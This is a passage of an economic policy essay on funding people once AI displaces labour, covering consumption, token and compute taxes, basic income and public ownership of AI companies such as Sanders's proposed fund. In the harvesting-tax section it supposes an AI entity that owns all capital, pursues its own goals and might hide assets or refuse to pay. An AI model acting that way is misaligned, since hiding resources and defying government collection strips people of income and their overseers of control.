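The equal payment makes a consumption tax benefit poorer people, although such taxes have a reputation for hurting them because they spend a larger share of their income. If half the population spends $20,000 a year before tax and the other half spends $200,000, a 37.5% tax collects $7,500 from each person in the first group and $75,000 from each in the second. Sharing the revenue equally gives everyone $41,250, so each person in the poorer half comes out $33,750 ahead.

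If labour disappeared entirely, the best policy in theory would be to raise the consumption tax without limit, until the equal payments determined what everyone could buy. In practice, people would evade a very high tax or make things at home instead of buying them. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing some goods more than others to reduce these distortions. Once the consumption tax reaches its practical limit, they would add a tax on the return to capital, because a small one redistributes income while reducing investment only slightly.

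Ye and Benzell (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, also favour consumption taxes over taxes on companies, for a different reason. In the simulation, firms leave a country that funds a universal basic income (UBI) from its corporate tax. Funding the UBI from value-added tax (VAT) or a progressive income tax works better.

The case against taxing capital is weaker during the transition. The proof that everyone can gain from replacing a capital tax with a consumption tax assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. The second assumption would fail for anyone whose occupation disappears because of AI. An unexpected rise in consumption tax also falls on existing savings, so pensioners who paid income tax while they worked would pay tax again when they spent their savings. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that the economists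 Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommend taxing capital income even in today's economy.

### When AI systems keep the output

A consumption tax needs a very high rate to raise much revenue if people consume only a small part of what the economy produces. To collect 25% of output, the rate must be 37.5% when people consume two thirds of output, but 250% when they consume a tenth. Korinek and Lockwood describe two ways consumption could become such a small share. Ownership of AI might become concentrated among a few people who already consume all they want and reinvest the rest, or AI systems might accumulate resources for goals of their own. A consumption tax would collect nothing from reinvested profits, such as those a data centre spends on building more data centres.

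To study the extreme case, they imagine a single AI entity that owns all capital. Suppose it starts the year with capital K and, after production and its own spending, has G · K left. The government takes a share τ for people, and the entity reinvests the rest:

human consumption = τ · G · K

next year's capital = (1 − τ) · G · K

A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. Korinek and Lockwood assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount, and that people value each year at a fraction β of the year before. When wellbeing is added up over all future years, the part that depends on the tax is

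ln τ / (1 − β) + β · ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The total is highest when

1/τ = β / ((1 − β) · (1 − τ))

which simplifies to τ = 1 − β. If people value next year at 96% of this year, the best tax is 4%, the rate at which they discount the future.

This is 4% of the entire capital stock, a much heavier tax than 4% of profits. Suppose the entity has $100 trillion and ends the year with $120 trillion. The tax takes $4.8 trillion, or 24% of the gain. The remaining capital is still 15.2% larger than the year before, so the next year's revenue is 15.2% higher. A 10% tax would raise $12 trillion in the first year, but capital would grow so much more slowly that after about 15 years the 10% tax would raise less per year than the 4% tax.

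The answer depends heavily on the assumption about wellbeing. If people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11% at the same 20% growth, which would take nearly two thirds of each year's gain. They also assume that the entity spends the same fraction on its own goals whatever the tax, that this spending doesn't benefit people, and that the entity's own welfare doesn't count.

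The model's most doubtful assumption is that the entity pays. An AI that controlled the whole economy might hide its assets or refuse to pay, and the model doesn't account for either. A government can therefore use the harvesting result to decide how much to take only if it still has the power to collect.

Corporate tax is the existing tax most like the harvesting tax, because it already applies to legal entities that are not people. But it lets companies deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return on capital, and the harvesting tax is designed to collect part of that return. If a nonprofit owned the AI and the AI shared its aims, no tax would be necessary, because the nonprofit could spend about 4% of its resources on people each year.

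### Taxing rents

At either stage, economic rent, the return above what an investor needs to invest, is a better target than the normal return because a government could tax nearly all of it without discouraging investment. Land is the classic example because taxing it does not reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. They also expect monopoly profits to matter more if a few companies dominate AI.

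Identifying rent is difficult because a large profit may be a reward for risk. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion in a new kind of AI. Nine lose everything and the tenth receives $120 billion. Together they earn 20% on $100 billion, which may be no more than investors require for such a risk. But a tax authority that looks only at the winner sees a profit of $110 billion. A 30% tax on that profit takes $33 billion and leaves investors as a group with $87 billion, less than they put in. Investors who expected this tax would not have funded any of the ten companies.

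A cash-flow tax could solve this problem. Companies would deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but could not deduct interest, and the government would pay companies that made losses. At a 30% rate, the government would in effect contribute $30 billion of the original $100 billion investment and collect $36 billion of the $120 billion it returned. Investors would put in $70 billion and get back $84 billion, which is still a 20% return. This would be difficult politically as well as administratively, because the government would have to send billions of dollars to failed AI companies.

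Korinek and Lockwood find that when officials cannot separate rent from the normal return on capital, the best single tax rate on both is higher than it would be without rent.

### Robot, compute and token taxes

Proposals for a "tax on AI" usually mean one of the taxes in this table.

| Tax | What it falls on | When it distorts production | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or operating a robot | When businesses use the robots | Redesign machines to fall outside the legal definition |
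| Compute tax | AI chips or their use | When the chips are used to produce things | Put the data centre in another country |
| Token tax | Sales of an AI model's output | When businesses pay it and get no refund | Run an open-weight model on one's own chips, or sell finished work instead of tokens |

The general rule is to tax what people buy for themselves, not what businesses use to produce it. Suppose a bakery could save $4,000 a year by using a robot, but would owe $5,000 a year in robot tax. The bakery keeps its more expensive method, and the government collects nothing. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood would mostly reserve robot and compute taxes for the second stage, when governments need to tax capital directly.

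One exception is a tax meant to influence which technologies companies develop. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that taxing machines that replace workers could encourage companies to invest in tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax helps only while human labour still has significant value.

Advice to leave compute untaxed for now benefits AI companies, and Korinek (2026) lists an affiliation with the Anthropic Institute in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England. But the advice is based on a 1971 theorem about taxing production, and Korinek's paper with Lockwood also supports heavy taxes on monopoly profits, which would cost AI companies a lot.

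In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax on sales of a model's output. They argue that a country could then raise money from AI that its residents use, even if the model runs abroad. If a Portuguese accounting firm bought €1,000 of tokens from an American provider, a 10% tax would raise €100 for Portugal.

If the firm had to bear that €100 tax, producing accounts would cost more. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore treat tokens like other goods under VAT. The firm would get its €100 back, and its customers would pay tax on their final bill. People who bought tokens for their own use would get no refund.

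For enforcement, Irwin and colleagues propose checking token counts from outside, applying standard rates based on norms, and auditing the provider's systems from inside. They expect to use existing systems for overseeing AI computing. This seems optimistic because hardware that could report what chips compute is mostly unbuilt or untested. Sales records are a more practical starting point, but they do not cover AI that developers use internally or that people run on their own chips.

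A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens is a 10% tax when a million tokens cost $10 and a 100% tax when they cost $1. It would also favour models that divide text into fewer, longer tokens. Taxing a percentage of the sale price avoids both problems. Irwin and colleagues also discuss a tax on computing operations, which could cover internal use but would fall on production as well as consumption.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that a basic income funded by a token tax leaves inequality unchanged, while one funded by a tax on capital or compute reduces it. In their framework, production needs both thinking and physical equipment, including chips and robots. Once AI makes thinking abundant, equipment becomes the bottleneck and its owners receive nearly all the income.

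Part of the disagreement comes from what each framework leaves out. Growiec and colleagues deliberately do not specify people's preferences, so their framework cannot be used to estimate how much investment a capital tax would discourage. Korinek and Lockwood model saving, but they recommend token taxes as one part of a broad consumption tax, which would also apply when the owners of chips spent their profits. A token tax may be a useful addition to VAT, but neither analysis supports relying on it to replace taxes on wages.

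### Paying for a basic income from AI profits

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a UBI, even if no new jobs appeared. The government receives a share Θ of the income from AI capital, either as an owner or through a profit tax, and loses a fraction c of that to costs. If R is the share of national income that goes to capital, a total payment of B is affordable when

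Θ · (1 − c) · R ≥ B / Y

R rises with γ, the productivity of AI relative to earlier automation. The minimum productivity is

γ* = [ (B / Y) / (Θ · (1 − c) · R₁) ]^σ

where R₁ is the value of R when AI is no better than earlier automation, and σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another.

Nayebi estimates that AI would need to be five to six times as productive as existing automation to fund a UBI worth 11% of national output. In a country that produces $90,000 per person a year, that UBI would be $9,900 per person a year. The estimate assumes that the public share of AI profits stays at 15%. Raising the share to 33% would cut the required productivity to about three times the existing level, but increases above 50% would reduce it by less.

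By the first formula, with a public share of 15% and no costs, capital would have to receive 73% of national income to fund this UBI. Because capital can never receive more than 100%, a government that kept less than 11% of capital income could not fund the UBI however capable AI became. The formula for γ* does not reflect this limit, since it gives a finite threshold for any public share above zero.

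Nayebi describes the UBI as needing no additional taxes, but governments already spend what they raise from profits and would need more of it for existing services as revenue from wages fell. The saving rate is also fixed, so taking more of the income from capital never reduces investment in the model. Although the paper's title includes the word "rent", the public share also applies to the normal return, which Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing in the first stage.

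Monopoly lowers the threshold in the model because it creates more profit for the government to share. That is a poor reason to tolerate monopoly, because its higher prices would reduce what people can buy with their UBI.

### Google DeepMind's comparison

Google DeepMind researchers compared 24 labour, welfare and tax policies in *Economic Policy for AGI* and recommended building a strategy around a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people with low incomes through the tax system. For example, it might guarantee everyone $12,000 and reduce that by 40 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earned $10,000 would receive $8,000 and have $18,000 in total. At $30,000 the payment would be zero, and people who earned more would pay tax.

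A UBI of $12,000 with a 40% tax on all income would leave each person with the same amount as a negative income tax with the same guarantee and tax rate. Islam and Colombino (2018), in *The case for NIT+FT in Europe*, therefore treat several kinds of basic income as special cases of a negative income tax. In practice, a UBI pays everyone and taxes much of the money back, while a negative income tax pays only the difference between the guarantee and the tax owed, but needs up-to-date information about people's incomes.

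The DeepMind researchers call their strategy "least regret". In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result the best choice would have had in the same circumstances. A policy with low regret does tolerably well in every scenario, even if it is never the best. The researchers' scenarios range from mild disruption to an economy without human labour.

A negative income tax is a sensible choice by that standard. Its payments grow automatically as incomes fall, and nobody has to prove that AI took their job. But the government would still have to fund it. If wages disappeared in the country that produces $90,000 per person, guaranteeing everyone $12,000 would take a tax of about 13% on all income. Nearly all of that income would come from capital, so the government would have to decide whether to tax capital income directly or tax what the owners of capital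 spend.

The DeepMind comparison used an "automated, multi-agent evaluation". If the agents are AI models acting as judges, their agreement is weak evidence because they may share biases. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found that models from different developers had surprisingly similar preferences about AI strategy. The test was small and exploratory and did not concern taxes, but it suggests that consulting 24 models might be much less informative than consulting 24 independent experts.

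The ranking also depends on what the judges value. In an essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026), two Google DeepMind economists, evaluate eleven policies by their effects on people's agency and welfare, their durability across scenarios, and their feasibility. A large tax on capital might do well on welfare but badly on feasibility, and no simulation can determine how much weight to give each criterion.

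*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a universal basic income to a tax simulator in which a computer learns the government's policy. It trains the policy to maximise output per person, minimise inequality, or balance the two. It also compares results when two policies face the same random events with results when they face different ones. If the events differ, one policy may look better only because its events were more favourable. Using the same events removes much of that noise, but it cannot correct a mistake in the simulator.

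In the simulation in *Negative Income Tax and Universal Basic Income in the Eyes of Aiyagari*, at least 70% of workers vote for a UBI or a negative income tax. Support generally falls with wealth, but some of the very richest also vote in favour because people with a safety net save less, which raises the return on capital. Unlike the simulated workers, real voters do not all calculate their own gains accurately, and donors can influence real campaigns.

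Such models are useful for checking whether a proposal is internally consistent and for finding the assumptions that matter most. They can't show how people would behave in an economy without wages, because none has ever existed and so there is no data. Trials of basic income have the same limitation, since participants lived in economies where most people still worked.

Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined US federal debt under several combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher capital share. They concluded that policies that work in many scenarios would be especially valuable. There is still little agreement about which policies those are. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* describes research on economic policy for AI as almost entirely at the stage of generating ideas. It discusses proposals that Anthropic collected from outside economists and researchers, including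 a sovereign wealth fund and additional value-added taxes in case change is rapid.

Improving consumption taxes now is probably the safest first step, because a government can use them whether or not wages collapse. Many countries could raise more from the VAT they already have. The United States has state sales taxes but no national VAT, so it would have to create one, which would be much easier before federal revenue from wages starts to fall.

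## Public ownership of AI companies

A government could also get income from AI by owning shares in AI companies. As a shareholder, it wouldn't have to work out how much of a company's profit is economic rent, and it would still receive dividends if the company moved abroad. Most shares also carry votes, so public ownership could influence how companies build superintelligence. Governments usually hold such shares through a public wealth fund.

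### How Alaska and Norway do it

Alaska's Permanent Fund gets its money from oil. Since 1976, the state's constitution has required Alaska to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the fund, which now holds $91 billion, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena 2026). A state-owned corporation invests the money around the world and controls the voting rights on its shares.

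Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but most of the money it withdraws from the fund goes to the state budget. Each year the state withdraws about 5% of the fund's five-year average value, which would be roughly $4.5 billion for a fund of this size. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, which would cost about $0.9 billion even if all of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents qualified.

Alaskans have no right to a fixed share of the Alaska Permanent Fund's returns. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, although the fund had not shrunk.

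Norway's fund, also built on oil, holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* Instead of sending citizens cheques, the government spends about 3% of the fund a year on public services through its ordinary budget. The central bank manages the fund, votes its shares and publishes how it voted. The fund may invest only outside Norway, so officials have little reason to use it to favour businesses at home. It may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, so it has little power over any one company.

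An American AI fund would differ from those of Alaska and Norway, which saved money they already had. The US government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy shares, accept them as a gift, collect them as a tax, or get them in exchange for something else. In August 2025, for example, it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares, Tom's Hardware reports. An AI fund would also differ in holding large stakes in a few companies that the government regulates.

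### How much control citizens would have

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing wealth by how much control each gives citizens over capital. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Arrangement | Who owns the capital | What citizens control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Nothing |
| UBI | Private owners | Their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate the owners |
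| Public wealth fund | The state | The same, and through the state, a shareholder's votes |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Each citizen | Their own shares, votes and dividends |
| UBC with off-switches | Each citizen | Also the power to shut down some of the machines |

Control of the machines matters because a universal basic income depends on the state's willingness to keep paying. Trammell and Ho describe an argument that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers and rulers needed workers, who could go on strike. People whose labour is worth little lack that leverage, but they would regain something like it if they owned machines and could switch them off.

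This may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already make large payments to pensioners and disabled people, whose labour employers do not value much, and these have survived many changes of government. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners. There is no such precedent for a society in which almost nobody works, and even formal ownership might not survive there.

Giving people shares also doesn't guarantee much influence. If 340 million people each own a tiny stake in a company, no individual's vote matters, and if they own it through an index fund, the fund's manager usually votes for them. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run wealth fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than scattered shareholdings. A wealth fund is better at confronting a company's management, but UBC better protects people against a government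 that stops paying.

The state could instead give people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. One reason to provide shares directly is that many people would save too little or invest badly. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling large companies. To prevent this, a UBC scheme would probably need limits on selling. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who would rather have the cash, from a few very rich owners. A large fund can also invest in private companies that small savers cannot easily buy into, which matters while the leading AI developers are private or only starting to sell shares to the public.

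### The American proposals

Several versions of public ownership were under discussion in the United States in 2026. OpenAI proposed a fund in its April policy paper. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. President Trump has supported the general idea. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own half of the large AI companies.

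| | OpenAI's fund | Reported 5% stake | White House ideas | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the shares | For government and industry to decide | A gift from OpenAI, and perhaps from rivals | Undecided | A tax paid in newly issued shares |
| Public share | Not stated | 5% | Not stated | 50% |
| Who votes the shares | Not stated | Not reported | Undecided | A commission of seven |
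| Who gets the returns | Citizens, possibly in cash | Citizens, perhaps through investment accounts | Undecided | Citizens, in cash and public services |
| Status in early December 2026 | A proposal | No agreement announced | No fund exists | Not law, and no reported progress |

OpenAI first approached the White House about a stake more than a year before the July report, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the company hoped other developers would give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. That would be a limited form of universal basic capital (UBC), whereas the state would own the shares if a government fund kept them.

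Trump told reporters on 5 June that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing", as quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His cabinet was divided on how to do it, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supporting a sovereign wealth fund and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferring Trump Accounts, according to *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026). Trump had ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Schena found little progress by the following summer. The government instead made 30 separate investments in companies, worth $27 billion. Income from these investments returns to the government with no specified use, so buying AI shares in the same way would not commit anyone to helping displaced workers.

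Only Sanders's proposal has a full legal text, the U.S. Senate bill titled the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Officials would adjust the training threshold every year as training became more efficient, which the FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold does not allow.

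A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The fund would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not outvote it by holding special shares with extra votes. It could block any shareholder decision that needed a majority, and would need only a little support from other shareholders to pass one.

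Shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would also elect as many company directors as its shares allowed. These directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. As public representatives on the board, they could also learn about models that the company used internally and never sold.

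Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Congress would decide how much to pay people, as Alaska's legislature does, and nobody would have an enforceable right to a cheque.

About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, Schena reports. But on 19 June the bill had no number, committee or cosponsors, according to Columbia Gorge News, and it will lapse in January with the other unpassed bills. OpenAI and the White House had announced no agreement on a stake by early December.

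### What the shares would pay

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume 340 million Americans and a fund that pays out 4% of its value every year.

| Public holding | Value | Value per American | Yearly payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, at July valuations | $91 billion | $267 | $11 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic, at valuations discussed in November | $1.4 trillion | $4,044 | $162 |
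| Sanders's estimate for his fund | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |
| Half of companies worth $17 trillion | $8.5 trillion | $25,000 | $1,000 |

A 5% stake in each of the two leading developers would be worth about as much as the entire Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska divides its fund's returns among fewer than a million people, while a national fund would divide its returns among 340 million. The reported offer would therefore make almost no difference to household incomes unless the companies became many times more valuable.

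In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office promises more than $1,000 a person, based on an assumed 5% payout, which would yield $1,029. A $7 trillion fund requires companies worth $14 trillion. At their November valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would account for about a fifth of that. Most of the rest would have to come from others, such as Nvidia and the AI businesses of Microsoft and Amazon.

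Even $1,000 a year would not replace a wage. Paying everyone $12,000 a year at a 4% payout would take a fund of $102 trillion, nearly fifteen times Sanders's estimate. AI companies might become that valuable if they did most of the world's work, but a government could not rely on that.

The companies would also need cash to pay dividends, and the leading developers have little to spare. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Updates Its Prospectus* (Lü, 2026) puts the loss at $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Computing and infrastructure costs equaled 58% of third-quarter revenue.

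The net loss of $23.3 billion makes the business look worse than it is. Anthropic lost $104 billion over the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment related to its financing, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Lü reports that, without share-based pay, non-cash donations and settlement costs, the company would have made an operating profit of $4.1 billion over the same months. Annualized, that is about $5.5 billion, or 0.4% of the $1.5 trillion at which some investors were valuing the company.

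A 5% payout on that valuation would be $75 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The fund would receive only half, because private owners of the same kind of share would receive the same dividend. Anthropic also has about $70 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments due within a year, out of a total of $895 billion.

A fund can raise money from shares that pay no dividend by selling some of them. Alaska and Norway can do this. Sanders told reporters that his fund would rely on dividends and could not sell its stock, although he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports. (The bill says only that no payment "shall require" a sale, which might leave the commission free to sell voluntarily.)

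A good reason not to sell publicly owned shares in AI companies is that the public would lose votes with every share sold. A fund that sold 4% of its shares each year would have half as many after 17 years. But the leading AI developers do not pay large dividends, so owning their shares would not give a government both lasting control and an immediate income.

### Who would bear the cost

Pension savers own many of the shares that the bill would dilute. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asks whether this would take money from the ordinary Americans the bill is meant to help. Some would lose, but most would probably gain. If the fund held $7 trillion for everyone equally, each person's part would be about $20,600. Shareholders would lose half the value of their affected shares, so people who owned less than about $41,000 of them would gain on paper. This ignores any fall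 in the companies' value caused by the bill itself.

The effect on new investment is a more serious problem. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the fund already owns half of it, and the company sells new shares to raise $10 billion. If the money adds $10 billion to the company's value, the company is worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before.

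Those shareholders would break even only if the $10 billion created $20 billion in value. They would reject many investments that are worthwhile for the country as a whole, or pay for them with debt. The rule would also apply to shares for employees, making it more expensive to pay staff in stock. A growing company would also have good reason to keep its AI receipts just below $200 million, because its owners would lose half the business if it reached that threshold.

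Congress could fix much of this by letting the fund buy its part of each new issue of shares at the market price. The fund would then need cash for every round of investment, as a private shareholder does to keep the same stake in a growing company. A slower tax would also remove the sudden loss at the threshold. Under Altman's suggested annual levy of 2.5% in shares, the public would own about 22% after ten years and half after about 28.

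The 90-day deadline for separating AI from other business is another weak point. A company such as Google would have to move its AI business into a separate company with different officers and directors, even though its search, advertising and office software use the same models and data centres. Axios compares this to separating online from offline business in 1998. A mandatory split could take years of litigation, and the value of the fund would depend on what the courts counted as AI business.

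### Income that rises and falls

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Lü reports that investors who had expected Anthropic to be worth about $2 trillion were considering $1.5 trillion by early November, and that OpenAI lowered the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. If Sanders's fund lost a quarter of its estimated value, a 5% payout would drop from $1,029 to $772 a person.

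Sanders replies that the public would lose nothing if the shares fell, because it would have paid nothing for them. The public would not lose a purchase price, but families and public services would come to depend on the payments, and Congress would have to cut them or find the money elsewhere. Sanders's bill bases each year's spending on the fund's month-end values during that year, so a long slump would quickly reduce the money available to spend. Averaging the values over five years, as Alaska does, would make the reduction more gradual.

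One advantage of a fund concentrated in AI shares is that it could insure people against losing their jobs to AI. If AI replaces most workers, AI companies should become enormously profitable, so the fund would pay out the most when people most needed the money. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares will do badly, but people will still have their jobs.

Public ownership of AI developers would not insure workers if AI replaced them without enriching those developers. Competition between laboratories, or free open-weight models, could push the price of AI close to its cost. The profits might then go to landowners, chipmakers or businesses that used cheap AI to replace their staff, and a fund that owned only AI developers would miss most of those profits. OpenAI's proposal to invest also in companies that adopt AI would reduce this risk, and a fund that owned part of nearly every large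 company would reduce it further.

### A regulator that owns shares

Axios points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If suspending a model cut the company's value by 10% from the July valuation, a 5% public stake would lose $4.3 billion, and a 50% stake would lose $43 billion, or about $125 for every American. Officials who had promised voters a yearly cheque would find that loss hard to ignore.

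The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' profits, because federal corporation tax takes 21% of taxable profits, and regulators still fine profitable companies. A 5% stake would add relatively little to that interest, but it would put more pressure on officials than an equally valuable tax. A share price falls within minutes of a regulator's decision that hurts the company, while lost tax revenue appears gradually and nobody can trace it to one model.

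Trump asked the Treasury and the Commerce Department to draft plans for the wealth fund. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would also decide whether to suspend a dangerous model, so the same official could end up helping to run the fund and deciding cases that affect its value. Separating the two roles would help, but the White House has not planned to do so.

Sanders wants public ownership to strengthen regulation. His commission could vote against profitable but harmful decisions, and the bill would protect its directors from shareholders' lawsuits for doing so. Commissioners could not own AI shares or have recently worked for an AI company. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court has narrowed this kind of protection since 2020. The president would choose commissioners from lists supplied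 by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If the bill had passed in 2026, Republicans would have controlled all of those choices and might have picked commissioners whom Sanders's supporters opposed.

The bill would also stop the commission from using its shares to slow the race between AI developers. A shareholder with half the votes in every leading American laboratory could tell them all to slow down together, so none would fall behind the others. But the commission could not vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinated "the competitive conduct of such companies". The rule is meant to prevent price-fixing, but a court could easily apply it to a joint slowdown. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, so the bill should contain an exception for safety.

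A golden share, a special share that carries a veto over named decisions, would give the government control without the financial interest. Deutscher reports that the US government has one in U.S. Steel, which lets it stop the company from closing plants. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over decisions such as letting a model design its successor. It would not have to pay dividends, so officials would gain nothing by approving a dangerous model. They could still use the veto to extract political favours, as they could with any power to stop a model. The public would also need some other source of income.

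### Buying protection

Companies might also give the government shares in the hope of lenient treatment. Zuckerman warns that a fund could protect AI companies against regulation and competition. The timing of OpenAI's reported offer invites suspicion, because it came days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article describes an earlier, similar deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences.

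OpenAI was interested in a public stake before that delay, so the delay cannot have inspired the idea. Even so, protection would cost shareholders little. If they gave away 5% of a company, they would come out ahead if investors then valued the company 6% more highly, perhaps because those investors expected friendlier regulators.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the 50% plan might also make the government unwilling to let the companies fail. The bill sensibly bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money. It would be under pressure to do so if millions of people relied on the fund's payments. Spreading the fund across many industries would reduce that pressure, since the failure of one AI company would barely affect the payments.

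Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. These benefits seem more likely if a general law makes every company give shares on the same published terms than if officials negotiate with each company privately, because a developer could not then offer shares in exchange for a favour. On this point, Sanders's compulsory tax is better than OpenAI's voluntary gift.

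### Whether Congress could take the shares

A compulsory transfer would certainly face a constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that making raisin growers hand over part of their crop was a taking. Shareholders could argue that making them hand over half of a company is also a taking. The government would answer that the company issues new shares and nobody surrenders an old one, though the owners' holdings lose half their value either way.

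Even if the courts accepted the levy as a tax, it could still be unconstitutional. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, to be divided among the states in proportion to population. A state with 10% of the population would have to supply 10% of the shares, however few AI companies it had. Excise taxes, which fall on activities, are exempt from this rule, and Sanders's bill describes its levy as an excise on AI activity. But the amount a company owed would depend on its total value, not its AI sales, so a court might treat the levy as a direct tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to decide the related question of whether Congress may tax people's holdings.

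A profits tax that companies could choose to pay in shares would be much safer legally, because Congress clearly has the power to tax income. But it would raise nothing from a company until it had taxable profits, so the public would get shares later and might pay a much higher price for them.

Voluntary transfers avoid most of these problems. The directors of an ordinary company might face a lawsuit for giving away $43 billion of its stock, but OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. The government's authority to accept the stock is less clear, and Deutscher reports that the 5% stakes may require an act of Congress.

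## Sharing the gains between countries

A national tax or wealth fund pays the people of the country that runs it. Sanders's fund would send nothing to the Philippines, where about 1.8 million people work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, which earned the country about $38 billion in 2024. If American models took over that work, the workers would lose their wages, their government would lose the tax on those wages, and the United States would have the first claim on most of the new profit.

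*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) also describes a slower loss. Many countries have grown richer by making goods with cheap labour, and automation reduces that advantage.

Companies could send some of the gains abroad by promising part of their profits in advance. Governments could share tax revenue, or developers could share AI itself. (A joint project could also reserve shares for other countries, as MacAskill's does.)

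| | Windfall clause | Shared tax or royalty | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the giver gains | Goodwill, and perhaps less risk of a harsher tax | One set of rules instead of many foreign taxes | Customers, allies and influence over other countries' rules |
| What the receiver can enforce | A contract, if it is a party to it | Taxes on business in its own territory | Very little, unless it holds the chips or the weights |
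| How the giver could withdraw | Move the profits, or defy a court | Leave the agreement, or never ratify it | Close accounts, or stop exports |

### The windfall clause

To work out what a company owes under a windfall clause, O'Keefe and colleagues compare its yearly profit before tax with the output of the whole world, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. They call a profit of 1% of world output, which no company has ever earned, a windfall and suggest these brackets as an illustration:

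| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

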